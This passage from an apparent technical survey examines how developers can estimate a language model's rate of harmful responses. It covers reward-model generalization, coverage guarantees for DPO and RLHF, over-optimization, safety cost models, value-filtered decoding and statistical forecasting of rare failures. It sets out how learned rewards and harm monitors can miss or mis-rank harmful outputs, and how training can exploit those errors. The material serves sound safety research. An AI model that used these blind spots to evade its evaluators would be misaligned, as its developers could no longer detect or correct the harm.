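*LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) reports similar results for 4-billion-parameter models on reasoning puzzles, code prediction and Sudoku. The researchers gave the value function either the correct answer or other attempts and their rewards, and in every case it explained more of the variation in outcomes than an ordinary value function did. The gain was largest for Sudoku, where an ordinary value function has to predict whether a half-filled grid can still be completed. On Sudoku and code prediction, models trained with the ordinary value function did worse than models trained with a plain average of the rewards for the same prompt. The researchers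 think a poorly fitted value function early in training caused this. A value function can also become inaccurate when the policy changes, which is a concern for a developer who wants to reuse an old one.

Trained value functions can predict outcomes, at least for small models on tasks with checkable answers. But they were accurate because they learned from the policy's own responses, each with a reward. If a developer had 32 of the candidate model's responses to a prompt, each labeled for harm, the average label would already estimate the harm rate for that prompt. The value function would also estimate where in a response harm becomes likely, which could help to stop a harmful answer before it is complete.

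### Choosing among a model's own samples

Rankings have a much better record in selection, which means picking the best of several samples. Razin and colleagues also show, in their paper on reward variance, that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this task. Selection depends only on the order of the scores, so small differences between them do no harm. It also leaves the language model unchanged, so there is no displacement.

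Suppose a developer has the tuned model write four responses to the example prompt and shows the user the one with the highest score. If the scores rank A above both harmful answers, the user sees a harmful answer only when all four are harmful, so the harm rate falls from 40% to $0.4^4$, or 2.6%. This improvement depends on ranking C correctly. The tuned model's implicit reward ranks C first, so selecting with it would show a harmful answer almost every time C appeared among the four, and the harm rate would rise to 86%. Both scoring methods rank A above B, so checking them against the stored pair would not distinguish them.

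Even with a perfect ranking, whether the selected response is safe depends on how often the candidate writes safe ones. Selection could not have helped the model that never produced a Hamiltonian cycle. If 99% of a candidate's responses to some prompt were harmful, the best of 16 would still be harmful 85% of the time, and the developer would have to sample the candidate to identify such prompts.

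## Do the estimates hold for responses the data do not cover?

A developer who scores a candidate's responses with a reward learned from stored pairs is almost always scoring text that no judge has seen. Two rewards trained on the same pairs can give completely different scores to reworded responses like C, the unjudged harmful answer in the running example. The mathematical guarantees depend on how well the data cover the candidate's responses, and some tuned models fall very far short of the coverage needed.

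### Reworded responses and new subjects

Razin and colleagues trained implicit and explicit reward models on prompts that asked whether a language model agreed with a statement. They wrote four responses that agreed and four that disagreed, and always marked the ones that agreed as preferred. They then tested the reward models on the same responses and on paraphrases of them.

Both kinds of reward model ranked the original responses perfectly, even for new prompts. On paraphrases, the explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit models' accuracy fell to 2.2% on the training prompts and 1.9% on new ones. These are averages over four small language models with three runs each. The implicit models therefore ranked reworded disagreement above reworded agreement about 98% of the time, the reverse of how they ranked the original wording. Response C is a similar case, because it rewords the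 rejected answer B.

The test was easy to fail because only eight response texts appeared in training, and their exact words separated the two groups perfectly. A second experiment used ordinary preference data and six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained one set of reward models on general chat and another on mathematics. They had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the chat responses or translate them into French or Spanish to change the wording. They also tested the chat-trained models on mathematics and code to see the effect of a change in subject. The table gives the average accuracy; guessing would score 50%.

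| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Similar to training | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | New wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | New subject | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Similar to training | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | New wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | New subject | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit reward was more accurate on new wording in both settings, but accuracy did not fall to 2% as it had before. With chat data, rewording lowered the explicit reward's accuracy by about 9 points and the implicit reward's by about 4, but the explicit reward started higher and remained more accurate. On new subjects, the implicit reward was 10 points more accurate after training on chat, and both were close to guessing after training on mathematics. Razin and colleagues leave open why implicit rewards are sometimes more accurate on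 a new subject.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, had already found a smaller gap. They trained both kinds of reward model on one of three preference datasets and tested each on five others. The explicit reward was more accurate in 52% of the comparisons on data like the training data, and in over 90% on the other datasets. The implicit reward's accuracy was lower by 3% on average and by 7% at most.

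In one test, the reward models learned from summaries of Reddit posts and then judged summaries of news articles. In another, the prompts stayed the same but a different language model wrote the responses. The explicit reward did better in both. Going from Reddit posts to news articles is a much smaller change than going from chat to code, which may explain why this seems to conflict with the later result on new subjects. The test with a different writer is more relevant to a forecast, because a candidate also writes new responses to familiar kinds of prompts. That test favors the explicit reward, though only in ranking accuracy.

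### Why an implicit reward depends on exact words

The two kinds of reward model respond differently to a training step. Suppose a step uses a prompt $x$ with preferred response $y^+$ and rejected response $y^-$. The network turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, its hidden representation $h$. If these representations stay fixed during training, the explicit reward of some other response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ changes by

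$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y) = \eta\, g\, \big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y^+} - h_{x,y^-} \big\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $g$ is a positive number that is larger when the current ranking is wrong. The reward rises if $\bar y$ has a representation more like the preferred response's than the rejected one's. The particular words matter only through the representation, and language models tend to give texts with similar meanings similar representations.

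For an implicit reward, the change is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from $\bar y$ and one from a training response. Each term multiplies the similarity of the two tokens' contexts by a coefficient. If the tokens are different, with $\bar y_k$ in context $\bar c$ and $y_l$ in context $c$, the coefficient is

$$\rho = \big\langle \pi(\cdot \mid \bar c),\, \pi(\cdot \mid c)\big\rangle - \pi(\bar y_k \mid c) - \pi(y_l \mid \bar c)$$

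Suppose that in both contexts the model gives "agree" a probability of 0.5, "concur" 0.4 and a third word 0.1. The first term is then 0.42, and the coefficient for "agree" and "concur" is $0.42 - 0.4 - 0.5 = -0.48$. Training on a preferred response containing "agree" therefore lowers the reward of a response that has "concur" in the same place. If both responses contained "agree", the coefficient would be +0.42. Synonyms are especially likely to have negative coefficients, because each is probable where the other appears. The terms for the rejected response have the opposite sign, so training can raise the reward of paraphrases of that response.

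Razin and colleagues proved that, for one-word responses and fixed representations, an implicit reward has exactly 50% accuracy on pairs of words that never appeared as training responses, no matter how long training continues. Each training step changes the scores of only the two words in the stored pair. Normalizing the probabilities then shifts the log-probabilities of all other words by the same amount, so any two unseen words remain tied. An explicit reward can rank unseen words correctly if the representations separate good words from bad ones. The implicit reward's accuracy can fall below 50% on longer responses because their contexts vary more.

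The proof covers a simplified case, but experiments that trained the whole network still found the predicted weakness. Two other possible causes did not explain the gap: an implicit reward uses the representations of unfinished responses, and it subtracts the reference model's log-probability.

### Which guarantees require which data

Better generalization would help, but a developer may want a guarantee. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) proved in *Understanding Preference Fine-Tuning Through the Lens of Coverage* that a guarantee for DPO requires global coverage. When the data are the reference model's own responses, global coverage means that $C_{\text{all}}$, the concentrability coefficient for all policies, is bounded.

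Their counterexample has three responses, one of which the reference model never gives. Let that response be C, so that the reference model gives only A and B. Suppose the tuned model's implicit rewards for A and B, with the correct constant for the prompt added, are both too low by the same small amount $\epsilon$. The gap between A and B is then exactly right, and no number of comparisons between them would reveal an error. But the correct probabilities for A and B add up to 1, and the tuned model has multiplied both by $e^{-\epsilon/\beta}$. The rest must go to C:

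$$\pi(\mathrm{C}) = 1 - e^{-\epsilon/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, an error of 0.01 gives C a probability of 9.5%, and an error of 0.1 gives it 63%. The KL divergence from the reference model is infinite in both cases, but DPO never samples from the model it is training, so the divergence does not affect the loss.

Real language models give every response some probability, however small. Song and colleagues show that DPO's shortfall from the best policy is then at most on the order of $C_{\text{all}}$ times the typical error in its rewards. Since $C_{\text{all}}$ is at least 2.5 billion even for two-token responses, this bound guarantees a shortfall below 0.1 only if the typical error is below about $4 \times 10^{-11}$, ignoring constant factors.

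RLHF needs less coverage because it samples from the model during training and applies the drift penalty to whatever the model writes. If the reward model's scores never exceed $R'$ in size, the KL divergence cannot exceed $2R'/\beta$, and the data need to cover only policies within that distance. A later version of the paper, *The Importance of Online Data* (2024), notes that developers routinely clip or normalize rewards, which keeps them bounded. But the distance can still be large. With $R' = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$ the limit is 20, and a policy within it can give half its probability to a response whose probability has risen by a factor of about $10^{17}$. Song and colleagues acknowledge this problem and simply assume that the largest such factor is reasonably small.

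HyPO keeps the DPO loss but adds a drift penalty computed on fresh samples, which need no labels. On Reddit summaries from a 1.4-billion-parameter model, it had a lower KL divergence than DPO (25.2 versus 44.9) and a higher win rate (46.2% versus 42.2%). Its win rate was still lower than those published for RLHF.

A different definition of coverage could be easier to satisfy. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, require that

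$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi^*}\big[\Delta(x,y)^2\big] \;\le\; C\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D}\big[\Delta(x,y)^2\big]$$

for every reward function the model could learn. Here $D$ is the distribution of the stored responses, $\pi^*$ is the policy that the loss would ideally produce, and $\Delta$ is the reward's error after subtracting its average for each prompt. In other words, any reward that is accurate on the data must also be fairly accurate on the responses of $\pi^*$. Data containing only A and B could therefore cover C, provided that every reward the model could learn scores B and C alike. This is plausible for an explicit reward with good representations, but the paraphrase results make it doubtful for an implicit one. A developer would also need the condition to hold for the candidate's responses and not just for those of $\pi^*$ (both points are inferences from the definition).

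The guarantee also depends on how sharply the loss rises when a reward gap is wrong. DPO's logistic loss is almost flat for large gaps. If the true gap is 5 and the model estimates it as 10, the average loss rises by less than 0.03. Identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO, uses a squared loss, which has the same curvature everywhere. Agarwal and colleagues found that IPO outperformed DPO on a summarization task. Removing the reference model's probabilities from the loss made the results slightly but consistently worse. A better loss uses the existing comparisons more efficiently but adds no information about responses they do not cover.

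### Bad responses that look good, and good ones that look bad

Often the data do cover a response, but in only one or two comparisons, so it can get a misleading label by chance. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) studies how such labels affect training. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response whose true score is 1 lower than its competitor's still wins 27% of their comparisons. If C appears only once, against A, and happens to win, DPO will raise C's probability relative to A's.

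Rare responses can provably harm training even when most of the data concern the best responses. For any dataset of at least two comparisons, there is a problem with three responses and rewards between 0 and 1 in which DPO has at least a 10% chance of falling more than 0.15 short of the best available policy. The 10% comes from multiplying the 37% chance that a rare response appears exactly once by the 27% chance that it wins its comparison. The same result holds for IPO and several other methods.

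The opposite mistake is also possible. Training may largely remove a good response that the model initially gives often if the data contain that response only once and it happens to lose the comparison. A second proof shows that training can lower a model's average reward by more than 0.1, again with at least a 10% chance, even if the model starts as the best available policy. Keeping the trained model close to the initial one does not reliably prevent either mistake.

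For a safety estimate, the dangerous mistake is rating a harmful response as safe, because this makes the predicted harm rate too low. Rating a safe response as harmful makes the prediction too high, which might delay a release but doesn't expose users to harm. In training, though, both mistakes can cause harm. If a safe refusal is rated too low, training can replace it with a worse response, which raises the candidate's actual harm rate.

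Value estimates with a very low average error can still lead to a policy that performs badly. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), Fluri, Lang and colleagues call this error-regret mismatch, where regret is how far a policy falls short of the best possible one. They prove that, for a given data distribution, a small enough test error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error, some realistic data distributions allow high regret, and similar problems persist when training penalizes the policy for drifting from its starting point.

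For instance, suppose C makes up 0.1% of the data and a reward model gives it 1.1 instead of 0, while correctly scoring A at 1 and B at 0. The average error is only 0.0011, but a policy that maximizes this reward alone always gives the harmful answer C. With a drift penalty of $\beta = 0.1$ and the reference model from the original example, which gives C 20% of the time, the best policy for the learned reward would give C 52% of the time. If C were as rare under the reference model as in the data, the penalty would keep it below 1%. The penalty protects against errors on responses that the reference model rarely gives, which may not be the ones the data lack.

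Rashidinejad and Tian propose a method that limits both mistakes. It gives more weight to well-covered responses and gradually adjusts the labels of doubtful pairs until they stop affecting training. The method beat DPO by up to 13 points on one instruction-following benchmark. It was designed to train better models and does not estimate the harm that remains.

### Over-optimization and two corrections

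Over-optimization occurs when further training makes a model worse while its training objective keeps improving. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with DPO on Reddit summaries and compared DPO with their own method, chi-squared preference optimization. The table gives win rates after one, two and four passes through the data.

| Strength of the drift penalty | Passes | DPO | Chi-squared method |
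|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 0.05$ | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| $\beta = 0.05$ | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| $\beta = 0.05$ | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| $\beta = 0.005$ | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| $\beta = 0.005$ | 2 | 3.4% | 52.8% |
| $\beta = 0.005$ | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

With the weaker penalty, DPO almost ruined the model, while the chi-squared method stayed above 50%. The main difference is that DPO uses $\log z$, where $z = \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$, and the chi-squared method uses $z + \log z$. The extra $z$ adds a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows much faster than KL divergence when a rare response becomes common.

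Suppose the reference model gives a harmful response once in 10,000 attempts, and the learned reward wrongly scores that response 1 and everything else 0. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy under the KL penalty multiplies the odds of the harmful response by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and gives it 69% of the time. Under the chi-squared method, no response can become more than $1 + 1/\beta = 11$ times as likely as it was under the reference model, so the probability of the harmful response stays at or below 0.11%.

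*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) explains that methods without protection against overestimation typically need data that cover every policy. The chi-squared penalty provides such protection, so its guarantee depends only on how well the reference model covers the policy chosen for comparison. With $\pi^*$ now standing for any such policy, the measure of coverage is

$$C^{\pi^*} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

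averaged over prompts. For the example prompt it is 2 for a model that always refuses and 5 for one that always gives C. If $J$ is the average true reward and $\hat\pi$ is the trained model, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ and up to a constant factor,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; V_{\max}\, e^{2R_{\max}} \sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*} \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs, $R_{\max}$ is the largest true reward, $V_{\max}$ bounds the gap between implicit rewards, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the training could produce. The theorem assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the reference model generated the pairs. It also requires the right $\beta$, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose it from data. A choice of $\beta$ that requires no such knowledge gives a weaker guarantee.

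The other correction applies importance sampling to the training loss. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each stored pair's loss by a weight, which is the product of the two responses' probability ratios, capped so that a few pairs cannot dominate. For the example pair the weight is $1.2 \times 0.033 = 0.04$, so the pair hardly affects further training once the model has almost stopped giving B. In the paper's tests, other methods often performed best after 30–40% of the data and then got worse, while this one kept improving or leveled off.

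They also tested the chi-squared method on three benchmarks, with mixed results. On conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, GPT-4 preferred the model's responses to the stored ones 74.0% of the time with importance sampling, 71.1% with DPO and 67.2% with the chi-squared method. The chi-squared method was the best of the three on the second benchmark and the worst on the third. These models were trained with a moderate penalty and one pass through the data, so they were less at risk of over-optimization than the models in the table above.

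Importance sampling ignores any response that the reference model cannot produce. Nguyen and colleagues call this "a blessing in disguise" for training, because the model gets no updates based on guesses about unfamiliar text. The same property could hide harm in evaluation. If the logged responses came from a model that gives only A and B, a weighted estimate of the tuned model's harm rate would count the 1% from B and miss the 39% from C.

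### From cautious training to a cautious forecast

The chi-squared guarantee is a lower bound on the trained model's reward, so it can also limit harm, but only loosely. A developer could choose the reference model as the comparison policy, since its coverage coefficient is 1 and its harm rate may already be known. The guarantee would then limit how much worse the trained model can be than the reference model. Suppose rewards are 1 for safe responses and 0 for harmful ones, $V_{\max}$ is 2, and there are 100,000 preference pairs. Even if $\log(|\Pi|/\delta)$ were only 100, which is very optimistic for a large neural network, the limit would be about 0.47 before counting the unspecified constant. The trained model's harm rate could therefore be 47 percentage points higher than the reference model's without contradicting the theorem.

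A bound on one finished candidate can be tighter, because it does not have to hold for every model that training could have produced. Suppose a developer has a harm predictor $\hat g$ and has measured its squared error on labeled responses from the reference model. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$H(\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat g] + \sqrt{C^{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[(\hat g - h)^2\big]}$$

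Huang and colleagues use the same connection between chi-squared divergence and the accuracy of a reward on new responses, but for training rather than for forecasting harm. In the earlier example where the predictor was unsure about C, it estimated a harm rate of 20.5% for the tuned model. Its average squared error on the reference model's responses was 0.05, and the tuned model's coverage coefficient is 1.48. The upper limit on the harm rate is therefore $0.205 + \sqrt{1.48 \times 0.05}$, or 48%, which is above the true 40% and still low enough to be informative.

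This works because three short responses give a small coverage coefficient. For any model, the coefficient $C^{\pi}$ is at least $e^{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the model's average KL divergence from the reference model. The DPO model in the HyPO experiment had a KL divergence of 44.9 on summaries of at most 53 tokens, so its coefficient was at least $3 \times 10^{19}$. HyPO reduced this minimum to about 90 billion, which is still far too large for a useful bound.

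Cautious training could still make a candidate easier to evaluate. If no response becomes more than 11 times as likely, $C^{\pi}$ cannot exceed 11. A predictor with an average squared error of 0.001 would then have a margin of at most about 10 percentage points. That might be enough to detect a model that often misbehaves, but the bound assumes that training reached the best policy under the chi-squared penalty and that the labeled responses came from the reference model. Nobody seems to have tested such a bound on a language model.

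### Measuring coverage

Some definitions of coverage are useless for text. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) extends the concentrability coefficient to pairs of responses. This version compares two policies' probabilities for a pair with how often those responses appear in the dataset. It becomes infinite if the candidate policy can give even one response that the dataset lacks, and practically every real candidate can.

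A developer can estimate the coefficient $C^{\pi}$ by sampling the candidate and averaging the probability ratios, but a few enormous ratios can determine the average. Suppose the log-ratios follow a normal distribution and the KL divergence is 10. The typical ratio is then about 22,000, while the true average is about 485 million, and most of that average comes from responses that occur only a few times in a million samples. A smaller sample would usually make coverage look much better than it is. The KL divergence is easier to estimate and gives a lower bound on $C^{\pi}$, so a developer can often show that coverage is poor but rarely that it is good.

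If judges have not yet compared any responses, the developer can choose responses for them to compare that improve coverage. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that a suitable sampling policy, computed before training, can guarantee near-optimal coverage in all later rounds. The proof represents responses by a limited number of features, so its practical value depends on whether those features capture harm.

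The experiments on rewording suggest a check that needs less new human judgment. A developer can paraphrase responses that already have harm labels and see whether the scores change. If the paraphrase keeps the meaning, the label still applies. An implicit reward that scored B low and its paraphrase C high would fail this check. A reward that passed could still be wrong about harmful responses that differ in meaning from the labeled ones, and a developer would need new labels to find those errors.

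## Can an average value reveal rare harm?

Even a reward that scored every response correctly could hide a rare failure, because a value is an average over responses. Suppose harmful responses score below zero and all others score above it. One model scores 0.80 on every response, while another scores 0.801 on 99.9% of its responses and −0.2 on the rest. The second model's average is 0.799999, a millionth lower than the first's, but only the second model gives harmful responses. If it answered a million prompts a day, about 1,000 of its responses each day would be harmful.

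Estimating the averages more carefully would not help much. The second model's scores have a standard deviation of about 0.03, so reducing the standard error to 0.000001 would take about a billion samples. Looking at individual scores takes far fewer samples, since 1,000 responses have a 63% chance of including at least one score of −0.2.

An average limits how many responses can be harmful if the scores have a known range. If no response can score above 1 and every harmful one scores −0.2 or less, an average of 0.80 means that at most one response in six is harmful, which is much too high a limit to be useful.

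The difficulty comes from the scores being averaged. If they were the 1-or-0 harm labels from earlier examples, the two averages would be the harm rates, 0 and 0.001, but ordinary preference data don't provide such labels.

### Separating harm from preference

An overall preference mixes harm with helpfulness and other qualities, and it ranks one response above the other even when both are harmful. Dai and colleagues found that crowdworkers agreed with one another 61.7% of the time on overall preference, compared with 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety when they judged those separately. Training on the overall preferences made a model more helpful but improved its harmlessness much less than training on the separate judgments did.

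Their cost model $C$ learns from both comparisons and labels. If $y_1$ is the more harmful response in a pair and $y_2$ the less harmful one, the loss for that pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_1)-C(x,y_2)\big)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(s_1\,C(x,y_1)\big)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(s_2\,C(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $s$ is +1 for a response labeled harmful and −1 for one labeled harmless. The last two terms compare each response with an imaginary one that lies exactly on the border between safe and harmful and has a cost of zero. This gives the score a fixed zero, so the share of a candidate's responses with a positive cost is an estimate of its harm rate.

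The estimate is too inaccurate to reveal rare harm. The cost model trained on data from all three rounds of the experiment used the sign of the cost to classify responses as safe or harmful, and it was correct for 85.8% of test responses. If it misclassified 14% of both safe and harmful responses, a candidate with a harm rate of 0.1% would appear to have a rate of about 14%, and fewer than 1 in 100 of the flagged responses would be harmful. The model may make fewer errors on everyday prompts, where most responses are clearly harmless.

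Training can also rely on averages. Dai and colleagues first stated their goal as a cost of zero or less for every response. Because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this, they instead required the average cost to be no higher than $-d$, where the developer chooses $d$. If safe responses cost −1, harmful ones cost +1 and $d$ is 0.9, up to 5% of responses can be harmful. But if training lowered the cost of safe responses to −3, more than half of responses could be harmful under the same limit (an inference from the formula). The high-confidence test by Chittepu and colleagues has the same weakness because it also limits an average cost.

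The method greatly reduced common harm. After three rounds, human labelers judged 2.45% of the model's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, down from 53.08%. Many of these prompts were designed to provoke harm, so neither figure measures how often the model responds harmfully in ordinary use.

Separate labels are expensive, and people with different goals may still share a standard of safety. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, asked whether a reward model can learn that standard from ordinary preferences. They give each person a reward made up of a personal part and a shared penalty $K$ for every unsafe action. If

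$$K > 2L\,\max|r_{\text{personal}}|$$

where $L$ is the number of steps, everyone prefers any safe sequence of actions to any unsafe one. A single reward model fitted to unlimited comparisons then ranks them the same way.

If a whole response is treated as one action, $L$ is 1, and the condition means that no amount of helpfulness can make up for harm. Judges who favor answers that help with dangerous requests violate this condition. The assumption of unlimited comparisons matters too, because a real dataset may contain no example of a rare harm.

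A second theorem shows that if one group supplies a large enough share of the comparisons, the learned ranking matches that group's. The required share depends on the group's preferences but is never below half. In simulated control tasks where the majority supplied ten times as much data as the others, the learned reward still ranked safe behavior above unsafe, but it overrated whatever the majority liked. The safety ranking is reassuring for harms that everyone recognizes. If only a minority of judges would notice a harm, such as a subtle medical error, the learned reward could reflect the judgments of the majority who missed it (again an inference).

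Lin and Brown learn a set of skills from the preferences and train a second policy to combine them for each new task, rather than using the learned reward directly. Their method greatly reduced safety violations in simulated control and in a preliminary test resembling a language task, but it doesn't estimate how often violations will occur.

### Predicting an unsafe ending

A value function can predict harm directly if its reward is a safety label. In Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, the value after $t$ tokens is the probability that the finished response will be safe:

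$$V(x, y_{1:t}) = P_{\pi}\big(\text{final response is safe} \mid x,\, y_{1:t}\big)$$

This value assumes the model follows its own policy rather than an optimal one. One minus the value at the start of a response is the harm rate for that prompt. If the values were exact, averaging these rates over realistic prompts would give the overall harm rate.

To estimate it, the researchers sampled 16 or 24 responses to each of 5,000 prompts and had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model label each one safe or unsafe. They then trained a small network to predict the label from the language model's internal state at each token. During generation, their method rejects any token that would lower the estimated value below a threshold $c$ and draws another.

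They prove a limit on how often this disturbs a response that would have been safe anyway. If $p$ is the probability of a safe response to a prompt, the limit for that prompt is

$$P\big(V \text{ ever falls below } c \mid \text{the response ends safely}\big) \;\le\; \frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}$$

Among responses that end safely, the odds of an unsafe ending stay the same on average as the text grows. The odds can therefore reach ten times their starting level in at most a tenth of those responses. If $p$ is 0.9, the odds start at 1 to 9. A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to even odds, which are nine times as high, so at most 11% of safe responses would ever cross it.

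The proof holds only for the exact value, so the researchers also choose the threshold using held-out safe responses. The resulting limit on unnecessary interventions holds even if the network is inaccurate, as long as new safe responses resemble the held-out ones. But it doesn't limit missed harm. With the limit set at 5%, a network that gave random values would satisfy the guarantee and miss about 95% of harmful responses.

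The table shows results on three sets of prompts. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The ranges cover four parts of the response.

| Prompts | Harmful before | Harmful after | Limit on unnecessary interventions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 16% | 6.5% | 45% | 13–16 points |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 24% | 6.5% | 85% | 17–18 points |
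| BeaverTails | 14% | 7.5% | 65% | 16–20 points |

The filter removed roughly half to three quarters of the harmful responses, but at settings that also let it change a large share of the safe ones. The same Llama model labeled the training data and judged the results, so the network may have learned some of that model's mistakes. The researchers agreed with the Llama model's judgments on 91% of a balanced sample of 280 responses.

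The network is better at ranking responses than at estimating probabilities. Given one harmful and one safe response, it gave the harmful one a higher risk estimate about 94–96% of the time. But its calibration error was about as large as the harm rates. The training loss may be part of the reason, because it weighted unsafe examples at 0.7 and safe ones at 0.3 to make up for the shortage of unsafe examples. That weighting alone would turn a true risk of 14% into a prediction of about 28%.

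New labels could correct the probabilities for common harms. But for a harm that occurs once in 100,000 responses, even the largest training set here, with 120,000 labeled responses, would contain about one example.

### How many samples a rare failure needs

If a model fails at rate $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent samples is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-np}$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. A test with no failures in 100,000 samples therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.003%. At a million responses a day, a rate just below that limit would still mean about 30 failures a day.

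Seeing one failure also takes far fewer samples than measuring the failure rate. The last column below gives the number of samples needed to estimate that rate with a standard error of 20% of its true value.

| True rate | Samples for a 95% chance of at least one failure | Samples to measure the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 25,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 2.5 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 250 million |

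If the grader misses half of all failures, 100,000 samples with no flagged failures rule out only rates above 0.006%. Finding a new kind of failure takes even more data. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new misbehavior only if it appeared at least ten times, so with about 700,000 real responses, their detection threshold was roughly 0.003%.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

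One response per prompt gives little information about rare harm, because it either contains the harm or doesn't. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates the probability that each prompt produces the harm, which can be informative even when no sampled response is harmful. It then extrapolates from the prompts with the highest probabilities.

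Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Their method assumes that, for large $n$,

$$-\ln Q(n) \approx b\,n^{-k}$$

and it finds $b$ and $k$ by fitting a straight line, after taking logs, to the ten riskiest prompts in the test. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. In an invented test of 1,000 prompts, the first two rows below are measurements and the others are forecasts:

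| Prompt's risk ranking | Probability of a harmful response |
|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 0.0001% |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% |
| Top 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% |

Sampling one response to each of the 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have revealed no harm. The forecast suggests that the riskiest of 100,000 prompts would produce harm almost 2% of the time.

The researchers tested this with requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance, and the harmful output to predict was one specific sentence, whose probability takes little compute to calculate. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the sentence's highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of 10 of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about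 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a normal curve to all the scores. If the 72% and the factor of 50 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average.

Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake. The method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 responses per request and searched them for a key term. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5, but this task was easier because 100 samples can measure only fairly high probabilities.

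The method also assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts a model receives in use. Jones and colleagues note that attackers may adapt to a model and that people may find new uses for it. They tested extrapolation over at most three orders of magnitude, whereas popular models receive billions of prompts. A failure that depends on an unusual trigger might not affect the ten riskiest test prompts, in which case the fitted line would not predict it.

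### Directing samples toward likely failures

A value function that is too inaccurate to give a rate could still show where to look for failures. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily where misbehavior is likely and then correcting for the resulting bias. A developer could sort prompts into groups by predicted risk, sample randomly within each group and calculate

$$\hat H = \sum_k W_k\,\hat h_k$$

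where $W_k$ is the group's share of all prompts and $\hat h_k$ is the harm rate observed in it. The value function affects only the grouping, so its mistakes make the estimate less precise without biasing it.

Suppose the value function puts 1% of prompts in a high-risk group where 1% of responses are harmful, and the harm rate for the other prompts is one in a million. The overall rate is then about 1 in 10,000, so 10,000 ordinary samples would contain about one harmful response. Splitting the same 10,000 samples evenly between the two groups would produce about 50 harmful responses in the high-risk group, enough to estimate that group's harm rate with a standard error of about 14% of the rate.

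The low-risk group would probably produce no failures, but 5,000 samples without a failure rule out only rates above 0.06%, six times the overall rate. The best estimate is therefore much more precise, but the upper limit on harm has not improved and now depends mainly on the prompts that the value function classed as safe.

The same idea applies to the responses to a single prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made unsafe versions of five small open models by adding a vector to each model's internal states. The vector is the average difference between the model's internal states on unsafe and safe examples. They sampled from these versions and corrected the results with importance weights. The methods for logged data use the same correction, but here the developer chooses the policy that generates the data.

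Long responses could again produce extreme weights. The researchers limited this by mixing the unsafe model's probabilities with the original's, and by switching to the original model partway through a response. The ratio for every token after the switch is 1.

The method was tested on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of them when it always chose its most probable next token, but gave at least one harmful response to 74% when sampled randomly 10,000 times per request. The weighted estimates needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match those from ordinary sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate harm rates of around 1 in 10,000. Even harmless rewording of a request could change its harm rate by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one prompt may not predict the rates for similar prompts well.

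A perfect value function would be an even better guide. Let $U = 1 - V$ be the probability of a harmful ending, and choose each token with probability

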